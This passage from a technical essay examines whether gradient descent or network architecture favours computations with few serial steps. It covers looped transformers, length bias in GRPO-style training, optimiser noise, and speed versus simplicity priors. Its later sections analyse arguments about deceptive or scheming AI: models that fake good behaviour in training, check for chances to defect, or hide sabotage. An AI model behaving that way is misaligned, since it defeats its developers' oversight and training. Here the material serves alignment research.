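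Popescu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment that bears more directly on SGD. They trained a four-layer transformer, looped up to six times, on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. For some versions, they replaced the gate with fixed weights that set how much each loop's prediction counted in the loss. One version weighted all six loops equally, and another put 30% of the weight on the first loop and 21% on the second. The table gives the average number of loops each version needed on new expressions, using either the same number for every expression or a rule that ended looping once the model was confident enough.

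| Weights in the loss | 95% accuracy, same loops for all | 98% accuracy, same loops for all | 95% accuracy, stopping when confident | 98% accuracy, stopping when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| More on early loops | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The second row shows that gradient descent could find a shorter solution. With equal weights, it found a longer one, even though equal weights also reward a right answer at the first loop. The network, data and optimiser were the same in both versions, so this is good evidence against a strong unprompted preference for fewer steps. However, it comes from only three random seeds, and the equal-weight models never reached 99% accuracy, so part of the difference may be that they had learned the task less well.

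Learned gates did worse. When the gate's target put the same emphasis on early loops, models with a simple gate needed an average of 2.8 loops to reach 95% accuracy, twice as many as models trained with fixed weights instead of a gate. Popescu and colleagues then froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on the models trained with fixed weights but did not improve the ones trained with a gate. The original gates had therefore harmed the computation itself, by changing how much training each loop received. Training also pulled all the learned gates in these experiments towards a target distribution, so the results don't show what a gate would do without that pull.

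In a related experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that reusing weights made long computations easier to learn. They compared a transformer with 12 separate layers to one with three layers run four times, so both could take the same number of steps. On expressions with 24 operations, the looped model got 92% right and the ordinary one 35%. Their scores were much closer with 10 or 16 operations. Ordinary transformers may therefore do worse on long computations because they have to learn the same rule in several layers.

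### Longer answers under reinforcement learning

A language model can also take more serial steps by writing a longer chain of thought. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each question and a program checks them. Training then uses stochastic gradients to make the tokens in good answers more likely and those in bad answers less likely. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right does not penalise length. However, the number of tokens is a less precise measure of serial steps than the number of loops, because repetition makes an answer longer without making the reasoning deeper.

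Answers often grow longer during such training. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) notes that people often interpret this growth as a sign that the model is learning to reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) instead attributes part of the growth to the loss function of GRPO, a popular method.

GRPO compares the answers to one question with each other. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group has mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, its advantage is $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/s$. The method spreads this advantage over the answer's tokens and divides by the answer's length. Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each update, every token in an answer of $|y_i|$ tokens, in a group of $G$ answers, has a weight of

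$$\frac{A_i}{G\,|y_i|}.$$

Suppose a model has made a mistake that it won't correct. It can stop at 200 tokens or continue to 800, with equal probability, and the advantage is $-1$ either way. Ignoring $G$, which is the same for both, each token of the short answer has a weight of $-0.005$ and each token of the long one $-0.00125$. Training therefore pushes down the probability of stopping four times as hard as the probability of continuing. The two probabilities add up to 1, so continuing becomes more likely. For a right answer the signs are reversed, and stopping becomes more likely.

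| Answer | Divisor | Weight per token at 200 tokens | Weight per token at 800 tokens | Becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | its own length | −0.005 | −0.00125 | continuing |
| Right | its own length | +0.005 | +0.00125 | stopping |
| Wrong | 500 for every answer | −0.002 | −0.002 | neither |
| Right | 500 for every answer | +0.002 | +0.002 | neither |

The bias disappears when every answer has the same divisor. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, divides every answer in a group by the group's total number of tokens, which removes the bias within that group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found division by answer length in many open-source versions of PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't include it. The paper suggests that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

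Training can thus make right answers shorter and wrong ones longer without rewarding either change. The measurements fit this account. *RL in Name Only?* reports that a simpler fine-tuning method gave longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when GRPO trained a small Qwen3 model. That correlation alone is weak evidence, because hard questions could make answers both longer and more often wrong.

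A more direct test changed only the loss function. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) compared GRPO with GSPO, a related method that adjusts the probability of each answer as a whole, on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. The paper attributes both trends to how each loss handles length, and corrects GSPO by multiplying each answer's loss by the answer's length. An experimenter who had used only one of these methods might have attributed its effect on length to stochastic gradient descent itself.

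The reward can introduce a similar bias. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) rewards answers for which the gradient of the model's own loss is small, so that training needs no answer key. Because that loss is an average over tokens, the size of its gradient is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the answer's length. An answer four times as long therefore gets a gradient about half the size and a better reward. Multiplying the gradient's size by the square root of the length corrects this. Without the correction, answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

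If only correctness is rewarded, and longer answers are as likely to be right as shorter ones, the expected reward doesn't depend on length, so its exact gradient doesn't favour shorter or longer answers. Any remaining preference would have to come from batch noise or from side effects of other changes to the weights. None of these experiments isolates such a preference, because each has a penalty on steps, a target for their number, a loss that treats lengths unequally, or a task on which more steps give better answers. They do show that any such preference for fewer steps is weak enough for small changes in the loss to override it.

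## Does the bias come from SGD or from the architecture?

If a ten-layer network learns to compose permutations as a tree rather than a chain, SGD may be the cause, but there are other possible causes. Far more settings of the weights may implement the tree than the chain. The starting weights determine which paths carry a signal early in training, and weight decay makes some solutions harder to maintain. The data and the loss function determine which solutions fit and what counts as an improvement. Only the gradient steps and the noise that random batches add to them are strictly part of SGD.

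One way to isolate the effect of the architecture is to draw weights at random and keep only the networks that fit the training data. This procedure has no gradients and no order of learning, so any bias in the networks it keeps comes from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for the functions that networks compute in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In their main experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. They stopped each run once the network classified all the training images correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 test images and treated each pattern of labels as one function. From a million runs with different random starting weights, they estimated $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid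 S)$, where $S$ is the training set, as the share of runs that ended in function $f$.

They compared this with $P_B(f \mid S)$, the probability that random weights produce $f$, given that they fit $S$. For any function that fits, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce $f$ and $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit.

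Guessing weights at random until they fitted 10,000 images was infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used an approximation. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of images follow a joint normal distribution, called a Gaussian process. They calculated this distribution from the architecture and the images, conditioned it on the training labels and drew a million samples of the test labels. They treated these samples as an estimate for their own network, whose hidden layers had 1,024 units each.

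There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways to label the test images, but the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. SGD's average test error was 1.88%, compared with 1.61% for the random samples.

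The agreement also held, though less closely in some cases, for convolutional networks on Fashion MNIST, a recurrent network on film reviews and several variants of SGD. All these tasks had two classes and test sets of at most 100 examples. Larger test sets soon become impractical, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed.

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the architecture and that the optimiser has only second-order effects. Those effects can still matter in practice. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size reduced it to 2.14%. With squared error, larger batches gave better results.

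The agreement was also much weaker when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues explain this by the size of the regions that different functions occupy in the space of weights. If one region is larger than another by many orders of magnitude, SGD will probably end up in the larger one whatever its quirks. Randomised labels make the regions more equal in size, and when the sizes are similar, the quirks can decide the outcome.

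A more basic limitation for studying serial depth is that the experiment cannot distinguish between two ways of computing the same function. Suppose random weights produced the tree half the time and the chain half the time, while SGD always produced the tree. The comparison would still show perfect agreement, because both methods would find the same function every time. The Gaussian process also yields only labels, not weights, so it provides no sampled network in which to measure effective depth.

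### Why random weights favour some solutions

Random networks themselves tend to compute simple functions. Earlier work that Mingard and colleagues review explains this with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}.$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of the function's description length, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on the function. If $a = 1$, each additional bit of description halves the highest probability a function can have. The bound is an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. It also gives no reason to expect the tree more often than the chain, because both compute the same function and so have the same $\tilde K(f)$.

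A more recent argument is based on counting weight settings, which could distinguish the effect of SGD from that of the architecture. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) starts with a small network that fits the data and places it inside a larger one. In every layer of the larger network, some units copy the small network and the rest stay at zero. The weights leading out of the units that stay at zero can take any value, because they only multiply zeros. If 5 of the 100 units in each layer are copies, only 500 of the 10,000 weights between two layers have to stay within narrow ranges, along with the layer's biases (the constants added to each sum). One small network therefore corresponds to a huge region of weight settings that fit the data in the larger one.

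Madhow and Wang use this to bound the error of a network chosen at random from all those that fit. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can approximate the true function closely enough, and the large network has width $W$ and depth $D$, the error on new data is with high probability at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

for $n$ training examples, apart from logarithmic factors and constants. The small network's depth $d$ appears because an error in an early weight can grow as it passes through later layers. A deeper small network may therefore need more precise weights, which leaves it a smaller region. This is a plausible way for an architecture to favour short computations without any help from SGD. But some deep networks tolerate errors well, and for those the factor $d$ can shrink to something much smaller.

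The same counting gives a rough comparison of the tree and the chain in a plain ten-layer network. Suppose one signal carries each permutation, and the network composes eight of them as early as it can. The tree leaves 4 signals after the first layer, then 2, then 1, while the chain leaves 7, then 6, and so on down to 1. Over the first nine layers, the tree passes on 13 signals in total and the chain passes on 30. With 100 units per layer, each signal constrains 100 weights in the next layer, so the chain constrains 1,700 more weights than the tree. If each constrained weight can use only a tenth of its full range, the tree's region is $10^{1700}$ times as large as the chain's.

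This calculation covers only one layout of each algorithm and leaves out the difficulty of composing permutations inside a layer. It shows that the architecture could produce an overwhelming preference for the tree, but not that it does. Madhow and Wang bound the test error but do not measure how many layers the sampled networks use.

### Searching without gradients

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested real networks instead of an infinite-width approximation. The simplest method, guess and check, draws every weight at random until the network fits the training data. Pattern search moves one randomly chosen weight by a fixed step and shortens the step when no weight gives an improvement. A third method, described in the conference slides, adds random noise to the weights and keeps the change if the loss falls. Chiang and colleagues found that gradient-free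 methods reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples.

Guess and check is practical only for tiny data sets. A network that chose between two classes by coin toss would fit 16 examples once in 65,536 attempts and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the apparent equality to the starting weights. Chiang's group had drawn each weight between −1 and 1, which makes a network's outputs very large. Once such a network classifies an example correctly, its loss on that example can be almost zero. If the right class's output leads by 20, the cross-entropy loss is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so the gradient is tiny and SGD almost stops. Guess and check avoids this problem because rescaling a layer of these networks rescales the outputs without changing the predicted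 class.

Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 using 16 examples. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. Further training improved these networks' test accuracy in almost all cases, even though they already fitted every example.

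This is strong evidence that SGD can contribute a bias of its own. Peleg and Hein used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain the improvement. But they only used batches of two images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the gradient steps from the effect of their noise. The result also concerns accuracy and the margin between classes, and a network can improve both without shortening its computation.

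Wider networks did better under SGD but hardly any better under guess and check, which suggests that the benefit of width came from SGD. Extra depth tended to hurt performance under both methods. Random weights also fitted the data less often in deeper networks. But these depth results compare different architectures, whereas the question about serial depth is which solution a given deep network learns.

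In a later theoretical paper, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, using a product of several matrices. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. But they also proved that, for a purely linear network with suitably normalised random weights, guess and check improves with depth and approaches perfect recovery. Gradient descent did well throughout in their experiments.

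Depth helps here, which is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found. A likely reason is that products of many random matrices tend towards low rank, which suits a low-rank target but doesn't necessarily help with images. These networks are linear, so the result doesn't bear directly on serial depth.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman (2026) found that the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, across several architectures and data sets. Pakman estimated how many weight settings of binary networks give each combination of training and test accuracy. This method can handle larger training sets than guess and check.

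Pakman suggests that this reconciles the conflicting experiments, which used training sets of very different sizes. Mingard and colleagues found close agreement with 10,000 images, while Peleg and Hein found a large gap with 16. Mingard and colleagues also found that the agreement grew closer as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. So SGD seems to matter most to the choice of function when many functions fit the data. But the tree and the chain give the same output on every input, so more data can't settle the choice between them, and SGD could still influence it even with unlimited data.

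### What changes with the optimiser and its noise

Another approach is to compare optimisers on the same network. Muon, a recent alternative to SGD, gives all the independent directions in each weight matrix's gradient the same strength. In its simplest form, it replaces every nonzero singular value of the gradient with 1, so the weights move no faster in a direction where the gradient is strong than in one where it is weak.

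Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, analyse the effect in a two-layer linear network. Let $\theta$ be the strength with which the network has learned a feature and $\lambda$ its target strength. Under their assumptions about the data and the starting weights, ordinary gradient descent and Muon with the full data set follow, respectively,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(\lambda - \theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sqrt{\theta}\,\operatorname{sign}(\lambda - \theta).$$

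Under gradient descent, a feature with a higher target grows faster, whereas under full-batch Muon, features that start equal grow at the same rate until they reach their targets.

Small batches bring the difference back. Suppose the gradient is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and batch noise with a standard deviation of 10 affects both. The noisy gradient then has the right sign in 66% of batches for the first direction and 54% for the second. If each step has size 1, the average movement is 0.31 for the first and 0.08 for the second, which is close to the original ratio of four to one. With enough noise, the growth law becomes approximately

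$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sqrt{\theta}\,(\lambda - \theta).$$

The table shows when two features reach half their target strength if both start at 0.01. Each rule has its own unit of time, so only times in the same row are comparable.

| Training rule | Feature with target 4 | Feature with target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.50 | 4.60 |
| Muon, full data set | 2.63 | 1.21 |
| Muon, small batches | 0.83 | 1.56 |

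With the full data set, the weaker feature reaches its halfway point first only because it has a shorter distance to cover. With small batches, the stronger feature again reaches its halfway point first, but by a smaller factor than under gradient descent.

The noise can also change the final solution. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 20-layer network, with one weight per input in each layer, on a target that used only a few inputs. They used sign descent, which Muon reduces to in such a network. With the full data set at each step, the network fitted the training data but spread its weight over many inputs. With small batches or added noise, it recovered the sparse target. The architecture and data were the same, so this is good evidence that an optimiser's noise can create a simplicity bias.

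The effect varied in size among larger models. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches produced representations of lower effective rank. The effective rank of one part of its attention mechanism rose by about 42% as batch size increased across the range. In a Llama language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when the learning rate rose in proportion.

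"Parallel" and "sequential" in the title refer to the order in which a network *learns* features. A network can learn ten features one after another and then compute them all in parallel in one layer, so the results are not direct evidence about serial depth. They also don't show that batch noise gives SGD a similar bias. In this model, the noise averages out under ordinary gradient descent, but it matters for Muon because Muon applies a non-linear operation to the gradient.

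### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these comparisons measured effective depth. An experiment that did would need a single architecture with room for both a short and a long solution. Ten layers would be enough for composing eight permutations, provided each layer is wide enough for several compositions. Before training, the experimenter should set the weights by hand to implement the tree, and then the chain, to confirm that the network can express both and that they fit equally well.

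A new experiment should use training sequences of the same length and compute the loss only on the final answer, to avoid the two problems with the permutation experiments by Li and colleagues. Permutations of three objects would probably be easier to learn than permutations of five, but they allow other parallel solutions, which the experimenter would have to count separately.

After training, probes can show at which layer the answer becomes available. Interventions on intermediate results are also necessary, because a tree spread over many layers could look like a chain if we only counted the layers in use. With 100 runs per setting, a 70% share of runs would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 90%.

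The experimenter would then compare SGD with full-batch gradient descent, Adam, Muon, pattern search and random sampling. Batch size and weight decay interact in their effect on rank, so they need to be varied separately. The simplest way is to vary batch size with weight decay off, then vary weight decay at a fixed batch size. The learning rate needs its own comparison because it can offset part of the effect of batch size. The experimenter should also compare networks only once they reach a similar training loss. Otherwise, a setting that merely stops SGD early could look like a different bias, as it did in the dispute over guess and check.

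| Result | Most likely source of the preference |
|---|---|
| Random sampling finds the tree as often as SGD does | The architecture |
| SGD and pattern search both find it more often than random sampling | Learning by small improvements, with or without gradients |
| Only gradient methods find it more often, even with full batches and no weight decay | The gradient steps |
| Its share rises as batches get smaller, with weight decay off | Batch noise |
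| Its share rises only when weight decay is on | Weight decay |
| Its share changes with the scale of the starting weights | The initialisation |

Several of these could be true at once. Pattern search is a useful comparison because, like SGD, it may favour solutions where partial progress lowers the loss.

Random sampling would be the hardest part. A network that guessed among the six permutations of three objects would get ten training examples right once in about 60 million attempts, and ten examples are far too few to determine the rule. Pakman's way of estimating the number of fitting networks might handle more examples, but it would also have to produce sample networks whose depth one could measure. A smaller task would make sampling easier, but the solutions would differ less in depth. When composing four permutations, the chain takes three rounds and the tree takes two.

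A further test would start SGD from the hand-built chain, with small random changes to the weights, and train with cross-entropy, whose gradient doesn't vanish once every answer is right. If the network moved to the tree, training would favour the shorter solution even when a longer one was already in place. If it kept the chain, while networks with random starting weights usually learned the tree, SGD would favour the tree because it is easier to reach.

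## How does the bias relate to simplicity priors, speed priors and arguments about deception?

Much of the interest in a bias towards short computations comes from concern about deceptive AI models. A deceptive model, in this sense, has a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well in training only to keep training from changing that goal. Some writers on AI safety argue that a preference for simple programs would favour such models, while a preference for fast programs would count against them. They take both preferences from the theory of induction, where a prior is the weight a predictor gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Simplicity and speed have precise definitions in that theory, and neither involves serial depth.

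### Length and running time

Ray Solomonoff's prior, from 1964, weights hypotheses by program length. Suppose a universal computer, one that can simulate any other, reads a string of random coin flips as its program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program $p$ of $|p|$ bits is $2^{-|p|}$, so the chance that the computer prints something beginning with the string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-|p|},$$

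where the sum covers every program with such an output. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Running time has no effect, so a program that needs a billion years counts as much as an equally long one that needs a second.

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time $t$:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\}.$$

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines a prior that gives each program $p$ a weight of $2^{-|p|}/t(p,x)$, so adding one bit to the program halves its weight, as does doubling its running time.

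The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the original speed prior in 2002. It comes from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, every program of up to $i$ bits runs for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so a program with one more bit gets half the time. Phase $i$ has a weight of $2^{-i}$, and each program that prints $x$ in that phase contributes a further factor of $2^{-|p|}$:

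$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, this equals

$$\sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Length therefore counts twice, once because longer programs get less time in each phase and once through the factor $2^{-|p|}$.

This makes a difference even in a simple example. Suppose program A is 100 bits long and takes $2^{30}$ steps, about a billion, while program B is 120 bits long and takes $2^5 = 32$ steps. The table gives each program's penalty in bits.

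| Measure | Program A | Program B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (Solomonoff) | 100 | 120 | A ahead by 20 bits |
| Length plus log time (Levin) | 130 | 125 | B ahead by 5 bits |
| Twice the length plus log time (Schmidhuber) | 230 | 245 | A ahead by 15 bits |

The original speed prior gives the slow program, A, about 33,000 times the weight of the fast one, B. B gets more weight only when the output is long. If A needs $n^2$ steps to print $n$ symbols and B needs $n$, B overtakes A after about a million symbols under Levin's exchange rate, about a trillion under Schmidhuber's, and never under Solomonoff's.

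In theory, speed priors can also predict well. Filan and colleagues prove that if some program can generate a sequence in polynomial time, a predictor based on either speed prior makes a number of errors that grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. But no polynomial-time algorithm can compute either prior, so nobody can directly train a large network with one.

### Fast programs and shallow ones

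A speed prior can favour the longer serial computation, because running time in these formulas measures total work rather than serial depth. The chain and the tree for composing 1,024 permutations do the same total work, but the chain needs 1,023 rounds and the tree needs 10. Suppose the tree's program is 5 bits longer and all other work is equal. Levin's measure then favours the chain by 5 bits, and Schmidhuber's prior favours it by 10. If we replace running time with serial depth in Levin's formula, the tree's depth term is 6.7 bits smaller, so the formula favours the tree by 1.7 bits.

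Writers on AI safety use the term more loosely. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger applies it to a class of measures in his forum post *Musings on the Speed Prior*. Some combine a program's length with its average or worst-case running time, and others combine a circuit's size with its depth. These measures can lead to quite different solutions.

Hubinger gives the example of learning to simulate balls bouncing in a box, from training data in which balls collide only with close neighbours. A program that checks only neighbouring balls is faster than one that checks every pair, but it fails once the balls start to mix. With 100 balls, there are 4,950 pairs to check, but only 300 if each ball is checked against six neighbours. A penalty on total work therefore strongly favours the program that checks only neighbours. A penalty on depth favours it much less, because a circuit can check all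 the pairs at the same time. Combining the results for each ball, two at a time, then takes seven rounds if it was checked against all 99 others and three if it was checked against six neighbours.

The same distinction matters for an objection based on double descent. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Choosing the smallest network that fits would therefore give an error near the peak. Hubinger replies that this counts against a preference for small networks but not necessarily against a preference for shallow ones, since networks with a wide range of width-to-depth ratios perform about equally well. A commenter on the post adds that double-descent experiments vary the width, which leaves the number of serial steps unchanged.

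Hubinger also points to the human brain, which has a lot of memory but slow serial processing. If the brain's structure favours algorithms with few serial steps, people's ability to learn complex tasks suggests that this preference doesn't necessarily prevent good generalisation. This is some evidence that a depth penalty could be useful, but not that SGD applies one.

The commenter objects more broadly that priors over programs are a poor guide to neural networks, and that a circuit's probability under the random starting weights matters most. The sampling experiments by Mingard and colleagues partly support this view, but only for functions, not circuits, so they don't provide the missing prior over depth.

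### Why deception might take longer

The case that simplicity favours deception depends on the variety of goals a deceptive model could have. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it does well in training as a way to gain power for itself or other AIs later. A model with almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, could have a reason to scheme. Training could therefore select whichever of these goals is simplest to represent, whereas a model that does well without scheming needs a goal closely tied to what training rewards.

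Hubinger develops this argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. According to *Scheming AIs*, his toy analysis compares models that have the same world model and search method and differ only in their goals, so a shorter goal makes the whole model simpler. Carlsmith doubts one implication, that if training selected hard for simple goals and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest, a model trained to collect gold coins would end up with the hydrogen goal. Most accounts of scheming instead assume a goal with some connection to the training task.

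The case that speed counts against deception starts from the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds:

- The schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal.
- It has to check whether the time has come to stop cooperating, even though its developers may be setting traps.
- It may also sabotage its work before then, which requires planning the sabotage and hiding it.

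The third kind is optional and probably requires the most computation. Carlsmith compares it to spying on the Manhattan Project. A spy who only pretends to be loyal can behave exactly like a loyal employee, but one who sabotages the project has to act differently without getting caught.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* makes the trade-off more explicit by comparing three hypothetical programs, each of which searches for actions that serve a goal.

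| Program | What it stores | What it works out on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | a goal close to the one training rewards | nothing extra |
| Simple deceptive | a very simple goal of its own | why it should cooperate, and what training rewards |
| Fast deceptive | both goals, and a test for whether training is over | the result of the test |

The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so simplicity priors and speed priors both rank it lower. It might test for the factors of a number that nobody can factor today, since those factors would never appear in training. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so its ranking depends on how much weight running time gets relative to length.

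The post argues that storing a useful fact is usually more efficient than working it out again, because a search has to consider several wrong answers before finding the right one. It calls this intuition vague. If storing the rewarded goal takes 20 extra bits, however, Levin's measure favours the honest program only if working out that goal makes the whole run more than a million times longer.

A much stronger penalty on time would favour the honest program over the simple deceptive one, but it would also favour memorising the training data in a table. Hubinger therefore thinks that any workable speed prior needs a substantial simplicity component, which may lead it to favour the deceptive program again. He considers circuit size the most promising single measure, because the number of gates is itself a kind of description length and nobody has to choose how to weigh simplicity against speed.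 He doesn't know whether the resulting balance is right.

A prior over finished programs also covers only one route to deception. A model might acquire the wrong goal early in training, before it knows that it is being trained, and later start to deceive to protect that goal. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* sets this possibility aside. It also assumes that a model's goal is separate from its method of search, but one commenter doubts that training could produce a general search routine with no goals built in.

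### Can the fastest solution be deceptive?

In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could contain what he called a daemon, a predictor with goals of its own. A daemon predicts well while someone is selecting predictors, perhaps because it has realised that only good predictors survive, but under other conditions it may make false predictions that serve its goals. Minimal circuits might exclude daemons, again because of the extra reasoning. If a circuit uses some of its gates to work out why it should cooperate, a circuit without those gates would be smaller.

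In his reply, "Are minimal circuits deceptive?", Hubinger considers tasks where the circuit itself has to search for an algorithm. His main point, as *Musings on the Speed Prior* summarises it, is that a circuit can search faster if it does not look for the fastest algorithm. A quick search tends to settle on algorithms that are easy to find, which are likely to be simple. Strongly favouring speed in the outer search could therefore make the inner search favour simplicity, and so bring the risk of deception.

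For example, suppose a problem has two solutions, a 10-bit rule that runs for 1,000 serial steps and a 20-bit rule that runs for 10. Trying every 10-bit rule takes $2^{10} \times 1{,}000$, or about 1 million, steps, while trying every 20-bit rule takes $2^{20} \times 10$, or about 10.5 million. Finding and using the 10-bit rule therefore takes fewer steps in total until the circuit has used the rule about 9,600 times, when the time saved by the faster 20-bit rule makes up for the longer search. Hubinger's point is therefore strongest for a system that solves many different problems, each only a few times.

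Counting serial depth changes the result. A wide enough circuit can try all the rules at once, then choose a successful one through a tree of pairwise comparisons. This takes 1,010 steps for the 10-bit rules (1,000 to run them and 10 to choose) and 30 steps for the 20-bit rules (10 to run them and 20 to choose).

| Search | Total steps run | Longest chain, unlimited width | Longest chain, 1,024 rules at a time |
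|---|---|---|---|
| All 10-bit rules | about 1 million | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| All 20-bit rules | about 10.5 million | 30 | about 10,000 |

With unlimited width, the search for fast rules is the shallowest, so Hubinger's argument doesn't apply directly to a depth penalty. But if the circuit can try only 1,024 rules at a time, it needs 1,024 rounds to try the longer rules, and the search for short rules again has the shorter chain of serial steps. Real networks have limited width, so a preference for low depth would not reliably pass from the outer search to the inner one.

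Hubinger adds that simplicity priors may have a similar problem, since the simplest search procedure doesn't necessarily look for the simplest algorithm. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* expresses some doubt about his proof about minimal circuits. It also raises the question of why an inner search should find a strategy so much better than the outer search could have found with a little more effort.

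### Ten steps in ten thousand

Carlsmith estimates whether the burden of the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simple goal. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers and up to 10,000 serial steps for each input. Deciding to do well in training takes a schemer at least ten steps, and it can't start on the task until it has decided. The decision uses about $10/10{,}000$, or 0.1%, of the computation.

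To estimate the saving, Carlsmith assumes a network with a trillion parameters. If at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the network knows at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept takes at most a million parameters. A goal simple enough not to need those parameters would save 0.0001% of the total. The extra reasoning uses a share of the available resources a thousand times larger than the share the simpler goal saves.

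The saving is probably smaller than this, because a schemer needs a concept of honesty to fake it. It can save only the parameters that would connect that concept to its goal. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a network that represents $2^{50}$ concepts, so a 50-bit label could pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters.

Carlsmith concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity, but he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". That holds only if losing 0.1% of the computation matters more than losing 0.0001% of the parameters. Levin's exchange rate gives the opposite result. A run that is 0.1% longer adds a penalty of $\log_2 1.001$, or about 0.0014 bits, so even a saving of 50 bits is about 35,000 times larger. Neither exchange rate comes from measurements of SGD, and the conclusion depends almost entirely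 on which one describes SGD more accurately.

The estimate of ten steps may also be too low. Carlsmith's figure of 10,000 is close to the bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for Gemma 3, but that bound counts single arithmetic operations. Working out that good behaviour now will protect a goal later presumably takes far more than ten such operations. If each step takes a full layer, ten steps use 1% of a 1,000-layer network and about 8% of a 120-layer one.

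Greenblatt's results on multi-hop questions suggest that the speed penalty could be larger still, since all the models were at or near chance on four hops. If deciding to scheme took ten dependent steps of that kind, those models could not do it in a single forward pass and would need a chain of thought. It would then be wrong to describe the penalty as a small percentage. The steps might be much easier than recalling facts, though, especially if training data already contain discussions of deceptive models.

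A model also doesn't have to repeat the reasoning each time, because it could store the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights. Hubinger considers this a major weakness of the speed argument. Carlsmith replies that a stored conclusion takes up parameters too, which reduces the advantage in simplicity. Storing it could even end the scheming, because once the conclusion alone produces good behaviour, SGD might keep it and remove the long-term goal that led to it. But a scheming model would still have to check for opportunities to stop cooperating, and the result can change from one input to the next.

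### When extra reasoning lengthens the chain

Carlsmith describes two ways in which a schemer's extra reasoning could make SGD less likely to select it. The reasoning could take resources away from the task and so lower the reward, or SGD could favour fast computations regardless of the reward. The first does not require any implicit bias. However, a network that always runs all its layers gains nothing by finishing early, so the extra reasoning can lower the reward only if the task needs the layers or width that the reasoning uses.

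Suppose the task needs a chain of 60 layers and the extra reasoning needs 10. The network can do the reasoning first, as Carlsmith assumes, or do both at the same time and use one more layer to combine the results. Suppose also that each layer of the reasoning takes as much work as each layer of the task. That amount is the unit of work in the table.

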